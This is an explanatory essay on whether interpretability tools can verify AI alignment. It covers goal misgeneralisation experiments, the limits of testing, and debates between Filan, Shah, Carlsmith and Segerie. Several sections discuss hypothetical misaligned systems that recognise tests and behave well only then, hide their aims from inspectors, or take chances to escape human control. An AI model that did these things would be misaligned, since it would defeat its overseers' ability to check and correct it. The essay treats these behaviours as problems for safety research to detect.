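# Can interpretability tools verify that an algorithm is aligned? Explainability and alignment compared

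## What verifying an algorithm's alignment would require

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that examines a trained system's internals to learn how it computes its outputs. Some people have long argued that looking inside a system is the only way to establish that it is aligned, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) repeats the argument, stating that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". Whether the existing tools are good enough is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "establish" means.

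### Learned algorithms and the tools for reading them

Programmers write conventional software line by line, and another programmer can in principle read it. A modern AI system is instead a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Developers choose the network's layout, the training data and a score to improve, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the score is good. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

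The finished weights still carry out a procedure, transforming input into output in a series of steps. This procedure is the learned algorithm, and it may look like nothing a person would have written. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned it.

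Anyone who holds a network's weights can read every one of them, but it is hard to say what they do together. Most attempts start from the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers look in the activations for features, which are directions or patterns that stand for something, such as a concept. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

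A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for falsehood, they collect statements labelled true or false, record the activations as the model processes each statement, and fit a simple rule that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute and can be quite accurate. But an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may not use it, as Naseem notes, and researchers have to think of the property in advance.

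A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of properties. Researchers train this second network to represent the model's activations using only a few features at a time from a very large dictionary, and then to rebuild the activations from those features. Many of the features respond to a recognisable kind of input, and a person or another model labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. The rebuilt activations differ somewhat from the originals, so the dictionary misses part of what the model computes. Each label is also a hypothesis that still needs testing.

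Both tools belong to interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious part of that field, tries to recover the actual steps of the learned algorithm from weights and activations. Explainability (also called explainable AI or XAI) here means research into giving people an account of a system's outputs that they can follow. Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, lists some who separate the two terms and others who treat them as synonyms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) argued that they name distinct requirements, but 7 of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) treated them as interchangeable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that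 grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, uses "explainability" more narrowly, for methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular features of its input. Readers therefore learn rather little from a claim that a system is "explainable" until the author says which meaning is intended.

### Alignment, verification and validation

"Alignment" is also ambiguous. The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes an intent sense, in which a system is aligned if it behaves as intended, from a value sense, in which it must act in accordance with someone's values. People expect a translation app to translate when they ask it to, and nothing more, so the intent sense suits it. The value sense matters more for an agent that takes steps nobody asked for. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by defining alignment as behaviour "in line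 with human intentions and values". From here on, "alignment" refers to the intent sense, which is less demanding, unless stated otherwise.

Even the intent sense of "aligned" can refer to either what a system does or what it aims at. Song and colleagues observe that scientists still largely don't understand what goals, if any, today's leading systems have, and that nobody can inspect such goals directly. They write that much research has in practice settled for the behavioural half of the definition. This is a sensible way to work, but it means that when two people call a model "aligned", one may be describing its record of good conduct and the other its inner aim.

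Aligning a system is also a different task from checking whether it is aligned. Ji and colleagues call these forward and backward alignment. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls the second task the assurance problem and suggests that it may be much harder than the first. The essay adds that no AI system has ever been perfectly aligned, so the useful question is how much alignment is enough, and nobody knows the answer.

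Engineers have long divided the job of checking a system into verification and validation. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, express the distinction as two questions. In verification, the question is "Did I build the system right?", meaning whether it meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. Validation is about whether the specification captures what people want, or "Did I build the right system?" Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible and has a button that empties its container. The robot can meet this specification by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again until the battery runs out, because the specification measures the dirt collected instead of the cleanliness of the floor.

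Russell and colleagues also give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a flawless proof of this kind can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong set of requirements, as with the vacuum cleaner. No theorem can rule out the second problem, because proving that ψ is right would require a formal statement of "desirable" to compare it with, and anyone who had that statement would have used it as the specification.

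Validation is harder still for a general-purpose model. Under the definition that NIST takes from the international standards body ISO, validation concerns the requirements for "a specific intended use", but a chatbot that both drafts contracts and debugs code has no single intended use.

Training adds another gap. The developers' score serves as the specification, and even when that score is exactly right, the algorithm can learn a different goal that happened to earn the same score. Google DeepMind (2022) describes this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in which the system's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. The essay *When is misalignment just a bug* lists an ordinary cause of this among the engineering faults behind misbehaviour, which is training data that fit the developers' intended goal and a proxy for it equally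 well.

### Four claims of increasing strength

People who say that a tool "checks alignment" may have any of the following claims in mind, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The system has at least one fault of some kind.
2. A given fault occurs at a certain rate in use.
3. A named fault is absent.
4. The system is aligned.

Showing that a system has a fault takes only one input on which it misbehaves, and anyone can confirm the fault by running that input. A tool for finding faults can therefore be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. If a sparse autoencoder points an investigator to twenty suspicious features and nineteen turn out to be harmless, the investigator has lost an afternoon but still found a real fault. The tool may also miss many other faults without invalidating the one it found, but this makes a clean result very weak evidence that the system has no faults.

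Testers can estimate a fault rate by drawing n situations at random from those the system will encounter. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no faults is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p is larger than roughly 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a fault support a rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A system that handles a million requests a day could satisfy that bound and still produce nearly a thousand faults daily. The bound holds only if the test situations resemble real use, the testers recognise faults when they see them, and the system behaves the same way under test. Evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that somebody is testing it, threatens the last condition. A probe used to detect faults adds errors of its own. If it raises a false alarm in 1 harmless conversation in 100, its raw count of alarms is almost useless for estimating the rate of a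 fault that occurs once in 100,000.

Strictly, showing that a named fault is absent means showing that no input in scope produces it, so the tool must not miss any case. Tests of behaviour alone almost inevitably fall short of this standard. As Santos-Grueiro (2026) sets out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, they can detect violations and bound a system's behaviour within the conditions tested, but they cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in those conditions but different behaviour elsewhere.

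Two other routes are formal verification and a complete understanding of the learned algorithm. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that covers every input under stated assumptions. It works for some conventional software, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which Russell and colleagues cite and which engineers have checked mathematically against a formal specification. NIST calls formal verification "not generally achievable" for large AI models, and Song and colleagues likewise say that current methods give no strong assurance about leading systems. The second route requires understanding the algorithm well enough to rule out every mechanism that could produce the fault. Partial understanding is much less useful here than it is for finding faults, because a description that accounts for nine tenths of a computation may miss a fault in the remaining tenth.

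Verifying that a system is aligned would require showing that it has no faults, including ones nobody has thought of, and that its specification is right. A model's internals can provide evidence about whether it meets a specification. But its weights contain at most a representation of what people want, so checking the specification against what they actually want would still require validation, however good interpretability tools become. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar distinction on computational grounds. Known limits on computation restrict the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended use, but some restricted systems and properties may well remain checkable.

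### An exit that is always green

In a toy example, developers train an agent, a program that picks moves, to get out of mazes. They reward it for reaching the exit, which happens to be green in every training maze. Two different learned algorithms would earn full reward. One goes to the exit, which it recognises by the gap in the outer wall, and the other goes to whatever is green. Both take the same path in every training maze.

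Consider first an inspector who sees only what the agent sees and does. This is a black-box test, one that uses a model's inputs and outputs and nothing else. More training mazes will not help this inspector at all. By Bayes' rule, each observed path multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to that path, and since they predict identical paths, the ratio is always 1:

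P(exit | paths) / P(green | paths) = P(exit) / P(green) × 1 × 1 × 1 …

Even a million mazes leave the odds between the hypotheses unchanged if the hypotheses predict the same behavior in every one. The inspector needs a maze where they predict different behavior, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a "distinguishing" level. For example, the maze could have a grey exit on one side and a green tile in a dead end on the other. If the agent goes into the dead end, one run has found a fault. If it leaves by the grey exit, the inspector can rule out plain "go to green", but not "go to green when it is near, otherwise to the exit" or any other rule that agrees with the right one in the mazes tried so far.

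The green-seeking agent fails verification because the developers specified the right goal and the agent pursues a different one. If they had specified "reach the green square" instead, the same agent would pass verification in any maze, and only validation would reveal the mistake.

Real agents behave like this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. In a related game, the coin was always at the far right during training, and the agent learned to run right, often skipping the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the problem can be easy to fix when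 developers know which two things always occurred together in training.

Inspectors may not know what to test for. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that asking whether agents follow the yellow line's colour or its shape was not quite the right question. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. An agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the selection of mazes, developed different preferences. Offered a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others the gem. The pattern mostly fitted agents that had learned to detect the target through either the red or the green channel, a distinction few human inspectors would have thought to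 test. Some agents fitted no pattern. Of 512 trained to find a white line, one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Inspecting another model trained the same way with a different seed is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears in one training run out of 512.

In a white-box test, the inspector can also use the agent's weights or activations. The inspector might begin by training one probe to locate the exit and another to locate green. If both are trained only on the training mazes, they will be the same probe, because their labels are identical in every maze. Telling them apart requires mazes where the exit and green are in different places, as the behavioural test did. Someone who could read the agent's whole procedure from its weights would not need these mazes, but that is much harder than training a probe.

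Once an inspector with the right mazes has found activations that follow the exit, the next step is to show that the agent acts on them. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested this in one of Langosco's agents, a network of 3.5 million weights whose training mazes always had the target, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner. One layer of the network has 128 channels, each a small grid of activations, and 11 of them appeared to follow the cheese. At the square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the researchers replaced those 11 channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The agent's decision therefore depends on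 the cheese's location as represented in these channels, and to a lesser extent on other information they carry.

The agent had more than one goal, so calling these channels "the cheese goal" would be misleading. It went to the cheese in some mazes and to the empty corner in others. Three distances measured in the maze predicted which it would choose with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. A single channel can also represent several targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines another maze agent, in which the same channels represented a gem and keys of three colours, each with a different activation strength. An inspector who saw such a channel activate at a green exit would learn that the agent had noticed a target, but not whether it had done so because the exit was green.

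The last thing to show is that nothing else steers the agent. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowing its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical end with it. An inspector would need to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs to say that the agent never goes to green instead of the exit, even in mazes that nobody has built yet. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not get that far with their small network. Editing the 11 channels could redirect the agent to many parts of the maze, but moving the cheese redirected it more reliably, so some of the machinery for finding cheese lay outside those channels.

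## The argument that checking alignment requires knowing what the algorithm does

In the maze, an inspector who watched only behaviour could not tell two goals apart until somebody built the right maze. Many researchers generalise from cases like this one to all learned algorithms, and conclude that nobody can check whether such an algorithm is aligned without knowing what it does. Their argument has four premises:

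1. Tests cover only some of the inputs that a system will meet.
2. Two algorithms can agree on every tested input and differ elsewhere.
3. A capable misaligned system may behave well in a test because it recognises the test.
4. Testers cannot safely provoke some of the failures that matter most.

The conclusion is that checking alignment must use facts about the algorithm itself. Critics mostly accept the premises but disagree about whether the conclusion follows and how much knowledge of the algorithm it requires.

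### Support for the premises

A finite set of random tests can check a system fairly well as long as the test inputs resemble those in use. *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, a research agenda by Daniel Filan that the Alignment Newsletter summarised in 2020, starts from the problem that they may not. Filan pointed out that a deployed system helps to determine which situations it ends up in, and that people change their behaviour in response to it, sometimes to exploit it. Testers also cannot produce some inputs at all, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when Filan wrote. A system could behave well until it received those factors, which it could confirm with a single multiplication.

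An inspector who thinks to use a maze with a grey exit and a green dead end can tell the two maze algorithms apart, but such a test doesn't work on a system that recognises it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that does a good deal of interpretability research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

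The more reliably a system recognises tests, the weaker the evidence from its passing them. Suppose that a misaligned system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and that it recognises each test independently with probability q. It then passes n tests with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.9, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such a system. With q = 0.999, it has about a 95% chance of passing all 50, so a clean record would be almost no evidence against it. Assuming independence probably understates the chance of passing every test, since tests written by the same team are likely to share giveaways.

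The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the problem of dangerous failures "generalization without room for mistakes" in his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Developers can train and test a system only on safe inputs, but they then have to rely on it to behave well on dangerous ones, meaning inputs that give it a real chance to escape human control. If it takes that chance, they may not get another try. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because fewer inputs are safe to test. Even talking to a system that is very good at manipulating people could be dangerous. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly argues that at least some parts of a system's design will have to rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

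Carlsmith thinks alignment is difficult to get right the first time because several problems combine: testers may not recognise bad behaviour, they cannot produce every input they want, the system may be working against them, and they do not understand how it works. He does not think that getting something right the first time is hopeless in itself, since engineers managed it with the moon landing. A system also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one imaginable.

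### How much knowledge the advocates ask for

Advocates of looking inside a system differ widely on how much developers need to know about it. The least demanding view, called the understandability principle, is that the more designers understand about what is going on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it. Hardly anyone disputes this, partly because it is so vague about which facts matter or how many a developer needs.

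Amodei argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand a model's internal mechanisms. He gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do what its developers have trained it to refuse. At present the only way to find one is by trial. Opacity also makes it hard to show that a danger is real, since nobody can observe a model thinking deceitfully, and he suggests that this may be why the debate about such dangers has become so polarised. His long-run goal is something like a brain scan that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Developers would use it alongside training, much as a doctor uses scans before and after treatment. Anthropic's target for tools that reliably detect most problems was 2027. Such a scan would be very valuable, but detecting most problems would not show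 that a particular fault is absent.

Filan wanted developers to determine, before deployment, whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. This is a narrower question than whether the system is aligned. To answer it, developers would need what he calls mechanistic transparency, an understanding of how the algorithm behaves on arbitrary inputs, and not just an explanation of one particular output. Filan also asked that the method for obtaining this understanding not rely on machine learning, unless somebody had already made the learned part transparent and verified it. Few current tools would meet this condition, since even a sparse autoencoder is a trained network.

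Even a complete description of the mechanism would be of little use to a developer who did not know what to look for. Filan therefore paired transparency with a theory of agents whose definitions had to be structural, meaning that they refer to facts about a system that anyone can easily obtain before running it. One existing definition calls something an agent if people can predict its behaviour better by assuming that it pursues an objective than by working through its mechanism. Filan rejected this definition because it depends on what an observer finds useful, and because an observer can apply it only once the system is running, when it may already be dangerous. Belief and preference also need structural definitions. An inspector who wants to know whether a network prefers something, for example, needs a definition of preference that applies to weights.

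Filan thought that some definitions could be converted. Physicists can define temperature through the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, which on some views depends on what the observer knows. They can also define it as what a thermometer reads once it has settled. The two definitions agree for almost all systems, so the second can stand in for the first. No comparable measurement yet exists for preferences. Filan acknowledged that "optimisation" and "belief" had long lacked satisfactory computational definitions, and that extracting the information an inspector needs from a typical network might not even be feasible in a reasonable amount of computing time.

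Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) divides interpretability into eight levels, most of which build on the ones below. At the lowest level, researchers can inspect a finished model and understand some aspects of it in favourable cases. At the highest, their tools work in the worst case, on a model that is deceiving them, even when training puts pressure on the model to evade those tools. Hubinger also distinguishes inspecting a finished model from understanding the training process. He emphasises the second because he wants developers to get feedback on how changes in training alter a model's internal structure.

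The levels correspond quite closely to the premises. A tool that works only in favourable cases can find faults, but it does not address the possibility that an algorithm differs from a harmless one somewhere nobody looked. Addressing that possibility requires a worst-case tool, which must also work on deceptive models if the system might recognise tests.

### Helpful, necessary or sufficient

The claim that checking alignment "requires" knowledge of the algorithm has at least three readings. Internal knowledge may be helpful, so that a check that uses it is better than one that doesn't. It may be necessary, so that no check can succeed without it. Or it may be sufficient, so that anyone who knew exactly what the algorithm does would know whether it is aligned.

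Any one of the four premises supports the claim that internal knowledge is helpful. If tests leave two hypotheses open, another source of evidence may distinguish between them. This does not show that interpretability is the best use of a researcher's time, because other sources of evidence may take less work to obtain.

Some checks don't require internal knowledge of the algorithm. One bad output proves that a fault exists, however the test was produced. The argument that internal knowledge is necessary concerns stronger claims, that a named fault is absent or that the whole system is aligned. In the maze example, paths that both hypotheses predicted could not shift the odds between them. At least three things could: the weights, information about what this kind of training tends to produce, and a maze in which the hypotheses predict different paths. The premises about systems that recognise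 tests and failures too dangerous to provoke suggest that such a maze will sometimes be unavailable. But the four premises do not rule out learning enough from the training process.

The argument for necessity therefore needs the further premise that developers cannot tell enough about how a system will behave from knowing how they trained it. Filan stated this as a background assumption. Rohin Shah, who wrote the longest reply to Filan's agenda, was less sure and suggested that adversarial training might provide strong assurance. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another program) searches for inputs on which the system fails, and developers then train the system on those inputs. Filan answered that an adversary good enough for this would need considerable insight into the system to find those inputs.

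The maze experiments give both of them some support. A small change to the training levels did much to correct the coin-game agent that Langosco and colleagues studied, so knowing the training data can help a lot. But that knowledge would not have been enough to identify the one odd agent among the 512 that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in the same way.

None of the four premises supports sufficiency. They describe what is wrong with evidence from behaviour, but evidence from internals could also be inadequate, sometimes for the same reasons. Many white-box tests record a model's activations while it processes a chosen set of inputs, so they also cover only some inputs. Hubinger has pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception during a test. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power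 may likewise have no plan to seize it, even if it would do so given the chance. An inspector who searched that model's activations for such a plan would find nothing. To do better, the inspector would have to work out from the weights what the model would do in a situation it has never faced, which is much closer to Filan's mechanistic transparency than to training a probe.

### The comparison with people

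Knowing how someone's brain works isn't strictly necessary for trusting them, since people can reasonably trust a babysitter without that knowledge. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Nobody has a reliable lie detector that works directly on the brain, and what neuroscientists know about how brains process information does little to help predict what a given person will do. Most of what anyone knows about human character comes from behaviour.

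Carlsmith adds that researchers are in a much better position to study the behaviour of AI systems than that of people. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics and law restrict them. Researchers can run an AI system on a huge variety of inputs at computer speed, vary one detail at a time to isolate the cause of worrying behaviour, and repeat the tests after every change to the training. Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour across all the inputs that are safe and available for testing its "accessible behavioral profile", and imagines a button that shows developers a summary of this profile. People alone could not do all this, so he expects other AI systems to do much of the work.

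He also describes how such a study could support predictions about new situations. Suppose a system has a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with nearly any task, and developers train it never to press the button. They want to know whether it will hold back the first time it talks to a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of the training, then check whether the system presses the button when it meets them. If it holds back with fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, it seems quite safe to conclude, without looking at the weights, that it will also hold back with Dolphins fans.

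One good reply to the comparison with people is that trust in a friend rests on more than the friend's record. People are built alike, and they can draw on introspection and a long history of dealing with one another. Someone who expects a kind friend to stay kind is relying on knowledge of how human minds usually work, which may not apply to a learned algorithm. In the maze example, this corresponds to knowing in advance which hypotheses are likely. Carlsmith accepts that these advantages do not apply to AI systems, but thinks that running a large number of experiments may make up for their absence.

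The other reply is that trust in people also has limits. Most people would trust a good friend with their house keys but would be much less sure about giving that friend an option to take over the world, because years of ordinary kindness would not reveal how power might change the friend. Carlsmith separates two standards. The first is that developers should trust an AI system at least as much as they would trust a person in the same position, which he thinks may not be very hard to achieve for systems of roughly human ability. The second is that the system has to be safe enough in absolute terms. He says that the second standard is the one that matters, so the comparison with people cannot settle the question.

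The football example works because meeting Dolphins fans is much like meeting Jets fans. But the move from safe to dangerous inputs may not resemble anything that developers can rehearse. The example also assumes that the system is not trying to mislead anyone. Carlsmith regards ruling out such deception as the hardest part of the problem, because a misaligned system that hides its aims tries to behave just as an aligned one would. Testers could stage a fake opportunity to go rogue and see whether the system takes it, but a system cleverer than its testers may recognize the fake. Carlsmith suggests that tools that act directly on a model's internal picture of the world might help by making the fake more convincing than any written scenario could.

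He concludes that ruling out deception in advanced systems that understand their own situation will probably be very hard with behavioural methods alone. He is nearly as worried about relying on transparency tools, since moderately good ones could also miss a catastrophic case. The comparison with people does show that trusting a system doesn't require knowing its internals if the system isn't deceiving its testers and faces choices similar to those it has already faced. But the comparison is much weaker for systems that might be deceptive, and the premise about recognising tests is about those systems.

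### The cost of understanding a network

Shah's main objection was that mechanistic transparency takes too much effort. His first example was the laptop, which he did not understand at a mechanistic level despite years of training in computer science. Engineers design laptops to be understandable, and other people have put great effort into teaching materials about them, but neural networks have neither advantage. Filan replied that only the developers need to understand the system, and that laptop companies understand their products well enough. No single person has to follow every logic gate, as long as somebody understands each subsystem and somebody understands how the subsystems fit together.

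Shah withdrew the analogy, which he had meant only to illustrate difficulty. But the exchange brought out a difference between laptops and trained networks that probably matters more than the analogy. Engineers came to understand laptops over decades, one component at a time, as they designed them. A trained network is more like a laptop that "fell out of the sky" before anyone had made one. Developers could instead build a network from small modules they already understood, but Shah expected it to be less competitive than a network trained in one piece.

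Shah then made a rough comparison of the costs of training a network and understanding it. Training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50 at the time. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one such classifier, or $2.5 million at $250,000 per person-year. That was about 50,000 times the cost of training, and the work was not finished. Shah listed reasons why the ratio might be lower for other systems, such as the cost of collecting training data, which he guessed might reduce it by a factor of ten. In the Alignment Newsletter, he also predicted that the difficulty would grow faster than the size of the network, especially once systems became superhuman and used concepts that people do not have.

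Filan thought this estimate was too pessimistic, because much of the first attempt's cost came from learning what to look for. He was also working on ways to train networks that divide into separate modules, which should be easier to understand piece by piece. Shah's $2.5 million is all salaries, so AI systems that can do the work would reduce it. Carlsmith thinks interpretability is especially suited to this kind of automation, because experiments give quick feedback on whether an explanation is right.

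A check can be necessary even if it takes too much work to carry out. If mechanistic understanding were the only way to establish that a system is safe, and it took more work than anyone could do, then nobody could establish that the system is safe. Shah's answer was that developers should avoid putting themselves in that position. Because it is so hard to tell whether an arbitrary network is dangerous, he wrote, "you should be trying to solve a different problem". His alternatives included training methods that produce aligned systems in the first place, laws against building very powerful systems, and standard tests for common problems. He found each of these more plausible than a future in which developers understand a dangerous system mechanistically, see the danger and decide not to deploy it.

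This is a good reason not to make mechanistic transparency the only safeguard. But the original argument still partly applies, because developers who use a training method meant to produce aligned systems will still want to know whether it worked. Filan imagined transparency being useful for this check, whichever method they had chosen. Shah suggested that transparency could also make warnings more convincing. If researchers trained a deceptive system too weak to be dangerous and could show how the deception worked inside it, sceptics would find it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a strange bug. He wanted more people to work on interpretability, and objected only to the claim that it would reduce risk by serving as a final inspection.

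### Doing without interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went much further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He took a long list of uses for interpretability that other researchers had drawn up, including detecting deception, and argued that something else would probably work better for nearly all of them. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, its researchers would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. He also argued that interpretability researchers had mostly explained model behaviour that others had already noticed, and that even their own experiments almost always began with a set of prompts. He organised two hackathons on models that learn misleading correlations and strongly encouraged the participants to use interpretability, but nobody did.

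These observations are evidence that interpretability is not an efficient way to find faults, at least with the tools of 2023. They are weaker evidence about whether it is necessary, because prompting can reveal only the deception that a model fails to hide from it. Even if researchers had found a hundred cases by prompting, they would not know how many they had missed.

An experiment that Segerie reviews also shows how the alternatives can go wrong. Ziegler and colleagues tried to build a very reliable classifier for descriptions of injuries in text. Over several months, people searched for injurious passages that the classifier missed, using software that suggested rewordings, and the team trained the classifier on what they found. On ordinary test passages, the share of injuries it missed fell roughly 800-fold, from 2.5% to 0.003%. But a person with the same kind of software needed only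 twice as long to find a new passage that fooled it, 26 minutes instead of 13. Judging by the first result alone, the team would have greatly overestimated how safe the classifier was against somebody trying to fool it. Segerie counts this as a rather negative result for adversarial training, which is among the alternatives he favours.

His other main proposal is to make deception unlikely instead of getting better at detecting it. A model that can plan only by writing out its reasoning in plain English is much easier to monitor than one that plans in its activations, so he wanted developers, and if necessary regulators, to keep models that way. He put the probability of a set of hypotheses under which this would work at about 60%, whereas the researcher who had proposed them put it at 20%. Reading a model's written reasoning is a black-box test, so this would be an alternative to interpretability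 in the sense used here. But it is also an attempt to learn what the algorithm is doing, and Carlsmith classes it as a transparency tool. The proposal is therefore compatible with much of the original argument, except for the claim that the knowledge has to come from weights and activations. It depends on the written reasoning driving the model's behaviour, and Carlsmith notes that often it already doesn't.

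Some readers objected in the comments that Segerie was judging a young science by its immediate uses. One compared this to asking for the applications of electricity before anyone knew what electricity was, and argued that understanding networks from the inside is how developers will eventually make them safe by design. Segerie replied that this kind of argument could justify almost any research. Both seem to have a point. The history of science is a reason to fund interpretability, but a developer deciding this month whether to release a model cannot use a future breakthrough.

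Segerie's objections to sufficiency are stronger. He argues that a feature is not good or bad in itself, so researchers could not find the dangerous ones just by listing every feature in a model and checking the list, as some have hoped to do. If one channel of an image network responds to guns, the network may be dangerous, or it may only be able to recognise a dangerous object. Harm can also come from the way harmless parts combine, or from something outside the network, as when a system looks up instructions in a book and follows them. He also points out that people understand very well how nuclear weapons work but are not safe from them. This comparison is about danger in general more than alignment, since a bomb that explodes when its owners want it to is doing what they intend, but it is a fair warning against expecting that understanding a system will make it harmless.

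### A maze agent with a readable algorithm

Suppose that the inspector of the maze agent gets everything mechanistic interpretability could offer: a short program that provably makes the same moves as the network in every maze. The program goes to the nearest exit unless one of the exits is green, in which case it goes to the green one, however far away it is. The inspector can now predict every move the agent will make.

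Whether the preference for green is a fault depends on more than the agent's program. The developers wanted an agent that gets out of mazes, and this one always does. If they also wanted it to take the shortest route, it is misaligned in any maze where the green exit is farther away. But if green paint marks the exits that lead to the street and the others lead to a locked courtyard, the same program does what they would have asked for if they had thought about it. The developers may never have considered mazes with two exits, in which case they have no existing intention for the inspector to compare the program with.

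Far more ambitious plans also need this missing piece. ARC, a research organisation, is working towards a technology that would in principle describe the algorithms inside a model during training and flag deception. The plan still requires "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps the resulting states of the world, by how good they are.

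Some people think developers can check alignment without a complete account of what they want. Shah (2020), in *The Precipice we're standing at*, observes that he and his friends are confused about human values, yet he considers his friends more or less aligned with him and would be broadly content with superintelligent systems that resembled them. The developers of the maze agent could read the program, notice the clause about green exits and decide whether they mind it. That is much easier than writing down in advance everything they want from an agent in a maze, and without the program they would not have known to consider green exits. A general-purpose model would contain far more such clauses than its developers could read, and they would disagree about many of them.

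## Explainability and alignment as two research problems

Explaining a system and aligning it are different problems, and people can solve either without solving the other. For example, the inspector who can read the maze agent's program can predict every move, but still has to ask the developers what they wanted the agent to do.

Explainability researchers try to explain a system, usually one that has already been trained, to a person who needs to know something about it, such as a doctor or a loan applicant. The explanation has to be true and useful to that person. Researchers call its truth faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the computation that produced the output. Usefulness is harder to measure, and many researchers have instead measured plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can be good even when the system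 behaves badly, for example if it accurately describes how a lending model discriminates by race.

Alignment researchers have to produce a system that pursues what its developers or users intend, though those intentions are seldom written down. They succeed if the system does this in the situations that matter, including untested ones, even if no one can understand how it works.

Some algorithms are explainable, some are aligned, some are both, and some are neither. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of sorting mail by postal code, which people trust without asking for an explanation. This example belongs in the lower left cell of the table below.

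| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained** | The small network that learned modular addition through Fourier transforms. Researchers worked out its method, and its sums are right. | The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again. One sentence explains it, and nobody wants it. |
| **Not explained** | A machine that reads postal codes. It sorts the mail, and hardly anyone asks how. | The coin-game agent that had learned to run right, before anyone moved the coin. |

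The coin-game agent can also illustrate how explainability work differs from alignment work. Langosco and colleagues explained the agent's habit by moving the coin, which changed none of its weights. They largely corrected the habit by changing the training levels, without examining any agent's internals.

The table shows only that neither property guarantees the other. Both come in degrees, and explaining a system may still make it much easier to align. For example, knowing that the agent ran right made the remedy obvious.

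### Where explainable AI came from

Explainable AI grew mostly out of worries about individual decisions. Lenders, hospitals and courts were starting to use model predictions that neither they nor the people affected could explain. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, announced a programme called Explainable AI, which popularised the abbreviation XAI. DARPA wanted machine-learning models that users could understand and appropriately trust, without much loss of accuracy.

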